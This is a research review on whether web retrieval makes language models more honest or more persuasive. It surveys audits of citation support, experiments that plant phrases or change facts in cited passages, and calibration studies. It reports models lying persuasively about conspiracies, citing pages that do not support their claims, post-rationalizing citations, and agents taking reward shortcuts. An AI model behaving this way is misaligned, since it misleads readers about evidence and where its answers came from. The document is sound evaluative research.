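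The best support for this view is an experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People reported more trust in AI after a model had argued for a conspiracy theory than after one had argued against it. But when the researchers told the models to give only accurate information, the models became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

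That constraint was an instruction, not a set of documents. Retrieval might constrain a model in a similar way, but only if the sources are reliable and the model sticks to them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues similarly argue that whether persuasive AI leaves people better informed depends on how accurate it is compared with what they would otherwise have heard. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

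The reader's role is less clear. Visitors to Search Arena favoured answers with more citations, while the researchers in Hou and colleagues' study did not. This difference fits the idea that expertise and access to the sources matter, but the two groups were judging different kinds of answers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The intermediate position is worth holding only if some evidence could count against it. It implies that searching and finding poor sources can leave readers worse off than not searching, and that people who check citations should be misled less often than people who don't. Evidence that search helps readers even when it returns bad pages would support the more optimistic view, while evidence that it misleads them even when the pages are good would support the sceptical one.

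The three views disagree on six questions of fact. The sceptics' case depends most on the last one. Randomised trials can test it by showing people the same answers with and without citations.

| Question | Retrieval mainly makes models more honest | Retrieval mainly makes models more persuasive | It depends on source and reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the cited pages support the claims? | Yes, in most cases | Often not, though the citations look sound | More often where good pages exist |
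| Does the model use the sources it cites? | Yes: changing a document changes the answer | Often not: the model adds citations to an answer it would have given anyway | Mostly where its parametric knowledge is weak |
| Does retrieval make a model's confidence match its accuracy? | Yes: confidence drops when documents are irrelevant or disagree | No: any retrieved text raises confidence | With good documents, but not with bad ones |
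| Does retrieval make models less sycophantic? | Yes: evidence outweighs the user's opinion | No: the model finds sources for what the user already thinks | Only if the documents clearly contradict the user |
| What happens when the retrieved sources are wrong? | The model often notices and warns the reader | The model repeats the error with a citation attached | The worse the sources, the more errors get through |
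| Do citations make readers trust answers more than they should? | No: readers reject badly supported answers more often | Yes: good and bad citations raise trust alike | Yes for readers who don't check, less so for those who do |

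## Do the cited pages support the claims?

This is the easiest of the six questions to test, yet published rates of unsupported claims range from about one in nine to more than half. Some of the spread comes from real differences between products. The rest comes from which pages each study checks claims against and whether it reports a rate per claim or per answer.

### How researchers measure support

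A sentence often asserts several things at once, so researchers usually split an answer into *atomic claims*, each of which asserts one thing. A judge, either a person or a language model, compares each claim with its cited pages and decides whether they entail it, meaning that anyone who accepts the pages must accept the claim. Two scores summarise the verdicts:

citation recall = claims that their cited pages fully support ÷ all claims

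citation precision = citations that help to support their claim ÷ all citations

Gao and colleagues (2023) turned these scores into an automatic test in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. The test counts a citation as unhelpful if its page cannot support the claim alone and the claim's other citations support it just as well without that page. Here is an example with four invented pages, A to D.

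| Claim | Cited pages | Do they support it? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Cooper made the first cell phone call in April 1973 | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| He made it in New York | A, B | Yes, but only A names the city | 1 of 2 |
| He worked for Motorola | C | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The phone weighed more than a kilogram | D | No, D describes the phone but not its weight | 0 of 1 |

Recall is 3/4, or 75%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. The claim about the weight is true, but it lowers both scores because they measure whether the cited pages support a claim, not whether the claim is true.

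Both scores are imperfect. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that some statements need no citation, and that the precision rule can penalise an answer for citing more pages than it needs. Automatic judges also make mistakes. The one Gao and colleagues used matched human verdicts only 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision, partly because it could not recognise partial support.

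*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), an early audit with human judges, found that an average of 74.5% of citations across four AI search engines supported the statements they were attached to. Citations fully supported 58.7% of statements from Microsoft's Bing Chat and 67.6% from NeevaAI.

### Google's AI Overviews on trending searches

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) report the largest recent measurement in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of them, compared with the 51.5% that Grossman and colleagues found. The rate was probably lower because most trending searches are a few keywords rather than questions. For searches phrased as questions, it was 64.7%.

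A language model split the Overviews into 98,020 atomic claims and compared each one with the text of every page the Overview cited. It found that 11.0% of the claims lacked proper support:

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the page describes a loop around it, without entering orbit) |
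| The cited pages contradict each other | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page gives 2023) |

Omission was therefore the main failure. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts, and their final labels matched 98 of them. In the other two, the model rated the claim as better supported than it was.

Other features of the method probably made Google look worse than it was. The team did not download pages from social and video platforms, which made up 14.2% of the citations. If those pages supported every unsupported claim that might have come from them, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches also did badly because Google reported live temperatures and forecasts, and the cited pages had changed by the time the team read them. On the other hand, a claim passed if *any* cited page supported it, even if the page linked beside it did not. The median Overview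 cited eight pages, so a reader might have to open all of them to find the support.

Unreliable sources do not seem to be the main cause. Xu and colleagues rated websites on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, on which Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook about 0.4. Pages cited in Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.645 for the other results on the first page. This advantage is uncertain, because Aral and colleagues had found the opposite using broader categories, and the difference disappeared when Xu and colleagues used a measure based on how news sites link to each other.

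Whichever measure is right, the credibility of an Overview's sources had almost no relation to how well they supported its claims (r ≈ 0.045). Switching to more reputable websites would therefore not fix the citations by itself, which counts against one version of the view that everything depends on the sources. The subject made some difference. The cited pages supported 94.8% of claims about health and 93.7% of claims about politics. Xu and colleagues suggest that support is better on subjects with plenty of authoritative text.

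### Oumi's test: more correct answers, less support

The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports a test that the Times commissioned from Oumi, an AI startup. Oumi searched Google for the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Google's AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025, when the most complex questions went to Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers whose linked pages did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

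"Correct" here refers only to the question asked, while "fully supported" covers everything in the answer. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date of death.

Oumi's comparison of support rests on just 158 questions, according to the company's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026). These were the questions for which Oumi could reliably collect both the answer and its citations in both rounds.

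| Result for the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |

The 37% and 56% are shares of all the answers, although the Times reported them as shares of the correct ones. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%, so the rise is nearly the same. The rise is too large to attribute to chance, but the sample included only questions whose citations Oumi could collect twice, and these may not be typical. Results were similar in a larger sample of 1,609 Gemini 3 answers from February: 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported.

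*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that a Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes" because it used one AI to grade another, relied on a benchmark known to contain errors, and did not reflect what people search for. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the last objection was "somewhat valid" but that outside evaluations were crucial. SimpleQA is harder than everyday searching. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* (2026) explains that it contains only questions that at least one AI model had answered incorrectly, and that OpenAI designed it for models without internet access.

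Webb replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on SimpleQA and on a corrected version that Google built. A wrong answer key could distort the accuracy figures, but not the verdicts on whether a page supports a claim. The worry about one AI grading another does apply to those verdicts. Oumi's staff checked its judge by hand on 25 accurate Overviews and found few mistakes, but that is a small sample. Oumi also has a commercial interest because it sells a platform for building AI models, which Webb's article promotes.

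### Can 11% and 56% both be right?

Xu and colleagues' 11% is a share of claims, while Oumi's 56% is a share of answers. A small failure rate per claim becomes a large one per answer, because a single unsupported claim is enough to spoil the whole answer. If each claim has an 89% chance of support, independently of the others, an answer with six claims is fully supported about half the time:

0.89⁶ ≈ 0.50

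The Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected had 12.9 claims on average, and for an answer of that length the same calculation gives

0.89^12.9 ≈ 0.22

The actual share of Overviews with every claim supported was 41.9%, nearly twice as high, because unsupported claims clustered in certain answers rather than occurring independently. In 205 Overviews, the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims. Short answers also raised the share because they contain fewer claims that could be unsupported. Even so, about 58% of Overviews on ordinary trending searches contained at least one unsupported claim, very close to Oumi's result.

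But the arithmetic does not fully reconcile the two studies. Oumi's answers were much shorter, with 4,876 claims across 1,609 answers, or about three each. If 11% of those claims had lacked support, as in Xu and colleagues' study, about 70% of the answers would have been fully supported (0.89³ ≈ 0.70). Instead, 33% of the claims lacked support, three times as many.

A newer model can't explain the difference, since Oumi collected these answers only weeks before Xu and colleagues began. One likely cause is the questions, because pages that state an obscure fact outright are harder to find than pages about a recent game. Another is how much of each page the judges read. Many links in AI Overviews lead to a particular passage, and Oumi checked claims only against those passages, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of every cited page. Oumi's figure is therefore closer to the experience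 of someone who clicks a link and reads only the highlighted lines, while Xu and colleagues' figure applies to someone who reads every cited page in full.

### Chatbots and deep-research agents

In earlier chatbots, even the links were often wrong. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) describes a test of eight AI search tools by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that a Google search could trace to the original within its first three results. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. They seldom declined to answer, and some made up links. The test didn't measure whether sources supported claims, but readers can't use a made-up link to check a claim.

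Invented links have since become rare. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* that they made up 1% to 2% of citations. The team studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also sent 1,000 of the users' prompts directly to the companies' models. The team looked for support for each claim, starting with the citation next to it and moving outwards.

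The citation next to a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the platform and setting. Other citations in the same answer supported a substantial share of the remaining claims. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. Another 15% to 20% or more had no support in any page the search returned. This helps explain why audits disagree so much. An audit that counts only the adjacent citation will find most claims unsupported, while one that counts any retrieved page will find about a fifth unsupported.

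These products cite few pages, so it is less surprising that uncited pages contain a large share of the support. ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 pages per prompt, and its answers cited about four.

Deep-research agents cite far more, with mixed results. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC had 14 models write research reports using web search. The team then tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows six of the models.

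| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

As sceptics predict, the links nearly always lead to real pages on the right subject, but for half of the models in the table, the page failed to support the claim more than half the time. A reader who only skims the page may still be satisfied.

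When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on an agent's tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of links that worked and pages that were relevant stayed above 92%. The team thinks the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. Longer research may also lead a model to make more specific claims, which are harder to support.

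These rates may be too harsh on the agents. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the team applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant it to cover. Claims also failed if the judge was uncertain. Other tests have produced much higher figures. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), cited pages supported the claims 78% of the time for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In another test, built from real requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% on citation quality. These results vary too much to support a single rate for deep research as a whole.

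### Medicine and law

Xu and colleagues cite one audit from medicine and one from law.

In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used an automated checker called SourceCheckup. They found that the cited sources failed to fully support between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the model. In AI Overviews, only 5% of health claims lacked support, but most of the difference could come from counting whole responses instead of single claims. A response with 13 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of support, would contain at least one unsupported claim about half the time.

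In *Hallucination-free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues found that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, two large legal publishers, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, even though the tools search a curated library of cases and statutes rather than the open web. The team counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong, or if it stated the law correctly but cited a source that did not support it. A lawyer who copied such a citation into a filing could be in trouble even though the legal point was right.

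### True claims that the cited page does not support

Suppose an answer states that Cooper's phone weighed more than a kilogram and links to a page that does not mention the weight. The claim is true, but the link falsely implies that the page supports it, so the answer is less honest than the same sentence without a link. Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, described the reader's problem to the Times: "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?"

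A claim that the cited page doesn't support may still have a real source, such as a live weather feed or another page that the model found but did not cite. Other claims are common knowledge and need no source. The rates above therefore overstate how often answers are dishonest in any serious sense. They could also understate it, because a cited page can support a claim that the model wrote from memory.

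The more serious cases are claims that nothing in the search results supports. Amani and colleagues rated claims for factual accuracy, and in ChatGPT's answers these unsupported claims averaged 2.84, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. The unsupported claims are less reliable and harder to check, but they look much like the other claims in an answer full of links.

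In Webb's figures, the cited passages supported about 68% of the claims in correct answers and about half of those in wrong ones. Support is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that an answer is right. A reader who rejected every answer containing an unsupported claim would have rejected 57% of the correct ones. People who find unsupported claims in a few correct answers may reasonably conclude that a bad citation means little and stop checking, and then the links will not protect them when an answer is wrong. Developers could reduce the problem by leaving links off claims that no retrieved page supports, though the answers might then look less well researched.

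## Does the model use the sources it cites?

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and links to a page stating this. The model may have taken the answer from that page, or it may have answered from what it learned in training and then added a citation that fit (post-rationalization). The reader sees the same sentence and link either way, and a check that the page supports the sentence would pass in both cases.

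Wallat and colleagues reason that if a citation is faithful, changing the relevant fact in the cited page should change the answer or what the model bases it on, but adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not change the citation.

### Planting a phrase in the wrong passage

In one experiment, researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it real users' questions from the Natural Questions set, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase from the model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered passage for the phrase, they counted this as post-rationalization, because the passage contained the words but no information about them.

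The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was chosen at random, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it. These figures leave out the 30% to 37% of cases in which the new answer did not repeat the phrase.

The experiment measured how often a planted phrase attracts a citation. Its highest figure is therefore not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful, although the paper's abstract presents it as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". The experiment also can't show that an answer came from parametric knowledge, because the model could have read the answer in the right passage and then cited the wrong one. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and assumed that the extra text did not change how it reached its answer.

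### A control and a lower estimate

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" onto the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

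They also added a control, in which the model received the same passages without the planted phrase:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | phrase planted) − P(cites the passage | no phrase)

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without planting, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 100% of the time, because the researchers had picked passages that it already cited. After planting, it cited them 79% to 90% of the time. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence that the phrase came from, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

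Their main measure uses passages that the search returned but the model did not cite. The table shows how often the planted phrase led to a citation of such a passage, for the base model and three search agents that other teams trained from it.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
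| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the base model's rate on the Wikipedia sets at roughly one citation in seven, but pooling the three sets gives 12.9%, which is closer to one in eight.

The control does not explain why this is so far below 57%, because on this measure the control rate is zero by design. Removing the phrase restores the original prompt, in which the model had not cited the passage. Scoring explains part of the gap. If Wallat and colleagues had counted cases where the phrase did not reappear as failures to attract a citation, their 57% would have been about 36% to 40%. The models and the method of choosing phrases also differed. Khan and Bhuyan also allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to displace the original one, whereas Command R+ could cite several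 passages for the same words.

Even the lower rate may overstate the problem. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the planted words, so citing it could count as following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan raise this possibility but did not check cases by hand to see how often it applies.

### Training for correct answers

The three search agents were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The agents earned rewards for final answers that matched a reference answer, and R-Search also earned some for steps in its search. None of the rewards depended on whether citations were faithful.

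All three agents post-rationalized at about their base model's rate. Only one of the twelve comparisons with the base model was statistically significant, and it showed R-Search doing 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, so a smaller improvement remains possible. The agents might also behave differently in normal use, because Khan and Bhuyan gave them fixed passages instead of letting them search.

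Some researchers now reward agents directly for their citations. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) argues that agents rewarded only for the final answer can still earn the reward when they take shortcuts or hallucinate, so it adds a reward for grounding the reasoning in cited evidence. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a language model scores whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. The scoring also penalises irrelevant citations, because an agent could otherwise score well by citing everything it retrieved.

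These rewards should improve citation support, but an agent could still earn them in full by answering from parametric knowledge and then finding a good page to cite. To reward faithfulness, Khan and Bhuyan suggest running the planting test during training and penalising an agent whose citation follows the planted phrase.

### Changing the fact itself

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gives the false value, it must be using the passages. If it repeats the original, it is relying on what it learned in training.

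When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967 and cited them, so its answer was wrong but faithful to the passages. When they dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the model gave the correct year, 1977, but cited three passages that didn't contain that date.

Across six open models with up to about 15 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from parametric knowledge. Changing the documents therefore usually changed the answer, as we would expect if retrieval makes models more honest. Even among the 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without documents, it followed the altered passages for 191.

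But models rarely omitted the citation when they fell back on parametric knowledge. The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of such claims, about the same rate as for claims taken from the passages. Qwen2.5-7B made 35 such claims, all with citations, and none of the cited passages contained the value claimed.

The rate also depends on how implausible the false date is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% for dates moved by two to five years and 16.3% for dates moved by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the test partly measures resistance to bad evidence.

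Automatic support checkers were no better than chance at picking out the claims that came from parametric knowledge, probably because they didn't notice that the cited passages gave a different number. Abbas and colleagues attribute the result to models choosing citations that agree with their answers, but the passages cited in their test disagreed with those answers.

### What happens inside the model

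van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the internal steps that lead Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to add a citation. They ran each question with a document that answered it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and again with an irrelevant document. They then copied activations, the numbers that the model computes as it reads, from one run into the other, and measured how this changed its preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence:

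score = (preference after copying − preference with irrelevant document) ÷ (preference with relevant document − preference with irrelevant document)

A score of 1 meant that copying activations from the relevant run into the irrelevant one fully restored the tendency to cite, and 0 meant that it had no effect.

The decision to cite relied heavily on matching names. An early layer marked "Uganda" in the document, and the model carried this mark over to "Uganda" in the question. Copying the activation at that word in the question could restore or break the citation, although the question's text was identical in both runs. Many components in the middle layers then contributed. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but none could produce it alone. The activations at the answer were not among the most decisive, although van Dort and Heuss had expected a faithful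 citation to originate there.

This suggests that the model may cite a document because the document names the subject of the question, whether or not the answer came from it. Choosing citations by matching words would also fit the planting results. But van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they have not shown that answering and citing are separate processes.

It is also unclear how far the finding generalises beyond one model reading one short document. Strengthening the identified components restored more than 90% of missing citations on similar questions, but on HotpotQA, where each question requires several documents, it raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%. *FACTUM* (2026) found that the internal signs of a correct citation differ even between two Llama models, one with 3 billion parameters and the other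 with 8 billion.

Other work suggests that models keep some record of where an answer came from. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) identified a small set of components that point to the source text by default when a model answers from a document. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues asked four models whether an answer they had just given came from the document or from their own knowledge. Removing or replacing the document after the answer never changed the reply in their main test, but swapping in the internal state that another run had built up while answering changed it every time. The reply therefore depends on a trace left by answering, but that trace may record only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it.

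Models are poor at reporting such influences unless they are trained to. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether eleven frontier models would disclose that a user's suggestion had changed their answer. The models' accuracy, averaged over answers that the suggestion had changed and answers that it had not, was 50% to 66%, where guessing gives 50%. Training four open models on examples of what had changed their answers raised the score to between 85% and 90%. The frontier test did not use retrieved pages, so models may do better or worse at reporting the influence of those.

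### Does it matter how the citation arose?

If a page supports a claim, it gives a reader who checks it evidence for that claim, even if the model didn't use the page to write the claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that such a citation would still be valid if a different model had written the same sentence. *Citation Failure* (2025) argues that models should cite relevant documents even for facts already stored in their parameters, because the purpose of citing is to let readers verify the response. Scholars do much the same when they remember a date and look up a source to cite for it.

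Attaching citations after writing may improve support. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared four methods that cite while writing with four that add or check citations afterwards. Human raters found every claim properly supported in 78% of answers from the methods that cite afterwards, and in 69% from those that cite while writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses, although citing while writing was more precise on a fact-checking test. Wallat and colleagues, however, regard citations attached afterwards as unfaithful by design.

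A post-rationalized citation can provide more evidence than a faithful one. If a model would have dated the first cell phone call to 1973 without the page it cites, and the page agrees, the reader has two partly independent grounds for the date, rather than the one they would have if the model had copied the page. But the reader can't tell which happened, and a link that seems to show where the answer came from is misleading if the model didn't get it there.

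The danger is greater when the model's parametric knowledge is wrong. A model that takes its answer from a page will at least match that page, but if it settles on an answer first, nothing ensures that any page supports it. It may find a poor page that agrees, or link to a page that covers the right subject but contradicts the answer, as Qwen2.5-7B did in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues. In that experiment, the model was right and the researchers had falsified the pages. If the model's knowledge were out of date and the page correct, the same behaviour would produce a wrong answer with a link to a page that contradicts it.

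Someone who opened that link would discover the error, so for readers who check carefully, citation support matters much more than faithfulness. Readers who don't check have more reason to care about faithfulness, because they rely on the link as a sign that the answer came from a source.

### What a better test would need

A better test would change the relevant fact everywhere the model could read it. Abbas and colleagues at first left passage titles unchanged, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could give 2029 in its text and still reveal the original year. Correcting this cut the measured rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. Researchers should also use plausible false values and record the model's answers with no documents and with unaltered ones.

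Removing one page at a time can miss a source the model used, because another page may contain the same fact. Uncited pages can also affect the answer. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes an answer whose citations passed its audit, even though removing one cited source had little effect and removing any of seven uncited sources changed the output. The count of seven is less striking because the paper adjusts its cut-off for "influential" to each question, and about half of the documents usually pass.

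It is hardest to tell whether a model used a page when the page agrees with what the model learned in training, which is also the most common case. Changing the page creates a conflict that was not there before. *ContextCite* (2024) avoids this by removing parts of the prompt and estimating how much each part contributed to the answer. But when Abbas and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-7B, it was no better than chance at identifying claims that came from training. Their own best method averaged 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it mostly detected what the model already knew, not what it had used.

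The tests also need to cover current products. The citation experiments described here used open models, the largest of them from 2024. The fact-changing test works only on answers that contain a suitable number, but outside researchers could run it on frontier models by supplying the documents themselves. For live web search, the companies would need to run the test or let others alter the pages before the model reads them.

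## Does retrieval make a model's confidence match its accuracy?

In experiments, search usually makes answers more accurate, but it often raises the model's confidence in its wrong answers too. This matters for readers who don't open the links, because they can judge an answer by how certain it sounds only if the model sounds less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. Retrieval should make this easier, since the model can base its confidence on how relevant the retrieved pages are.

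### Measuring the mismatch

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, typically ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are correct:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. This example uses invented data for 100 answers in three bins.

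| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 20 | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 0.02 |
| Medium confidence | 30 | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0.00 |
| High confidence | 50 | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.12, or 12 percentage points. Across all 100 answers, average confidence is 64% and accuracy is 56%. The difference is only 8 points because the underconfidence in the first bin offsets some of the overconfidence in the last.

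A low ECE does not guarantee that the confidence is useful. If the model gave all 100 answers a confidence of 56%, its ECE would be 0, but readers couldn't use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Many papers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Others use the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, but the score can improve simply because the model gets more answers right.

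### Where the confidence figure comes from

Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence, as a number or in words such as "probably". They can also calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each piece of text it writes, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies often hide the probabilities, repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, and people do not normally talk in scores from 0 to 100. Hedging words are more natural but harder to measure. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has several language models convert each sentence into a confidence score, using examples of hedging phrases that people have rated.

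These methods can disagree because they measure different things. A model might write "Cooper made the call in 1973" without hedging, whether sixteen attempts all give 1973 or are split among four years. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found only a moderate correlation between the uncertainty in a model's wording and its actual uncertainty about the meaning of its answer.

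Retrieval makes confidence figures harder to interpret. If a page in the prompt clearly dates the call to 1983, all sixteen attempts may give that date even if it is wrong. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) describes a similar problem with the probabilities a model assigns to its text. An unsupported claim tends to have a low probability when the passages cover the question, and that can expose it. But when the passages are incomplete, the model may answer from what it learned in training and give a high probability to a claim that no passage supports.

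### The same model with and without search

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) makes the most direct comparison. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, without tools, with a prompt to use search, and after reinforcement learning had trained it to search. They then averaged the confidence the model stated on the questions it got wrong in all three setups.

| Question set | Setup | Correct answers | Average confidence when wrong |
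|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No search | 15.5% | 87.9% |
| Natural Questions | Prompted to search | 34.3% | 90.1% |
| Natural Questions | Trained to search | 43.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | No search | 18.7% | 85.9% |
| HotpotQA | Prompted to search | 22.4% | 91.1% |
| HotpotQA | Trained to search | 27.4% | 96.7% |

Search made the model more accurate but also more confident in its remaining errors. On mathematics problems, a tool for running code instead lowered the model's confidence in its wrong answers. On one set, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 97.1% without the tool to 89.0% after training with it. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search returns results whether or not they answer the question.

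They say that search markedly worsened calibration, but confidence in wrong answers is only part of calibration. If the model without search was about as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, it was overconfident by about 72 points on Natural Questions and 67 on HotpotQA. After the model was trained to search, its expected calibration error was 53 points on Natural Questions and 70 on HotpotQA. By this rough calculation, calibration improved on Natural Questions and changed little on HotpotQA. Higher confidence in errors could still mislead more readers if they are more likely to believe a confident answer.

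Other comparisons found that the overall match between confidence and accuracy got worse. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025) reports that the calibration error of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, rose from 59% to 65% with search enabled on difficult questions about the Chinese web. In *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), Jang, Cho and colleagues gave a retrieved document to a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had trained to state its confidence as a number. The model's accuracy rose, but so did its expected calibration error (ECE).

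Search quality strongly affects calibration. Xuan and colleagues also ran their search-trained 3B model on the corrected version of SimpleQA. With a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, it got 34.8% of questions right and its ECE was 0.61. With a web search service, it got 76.2% right and its ECE was about 0.21. If nearly all of the error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 96% with Wikipedia and 97% with web search. Its calibration therefore improved because better search raised its accuracy towards a confidence that was already close to 100%, not because it had become better at recognising when it might be wrong.

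Most of the controlled experiments on retrieval and calibration used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the main commercial products. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for newer models on 300 hard questions that require searching Korean websites.

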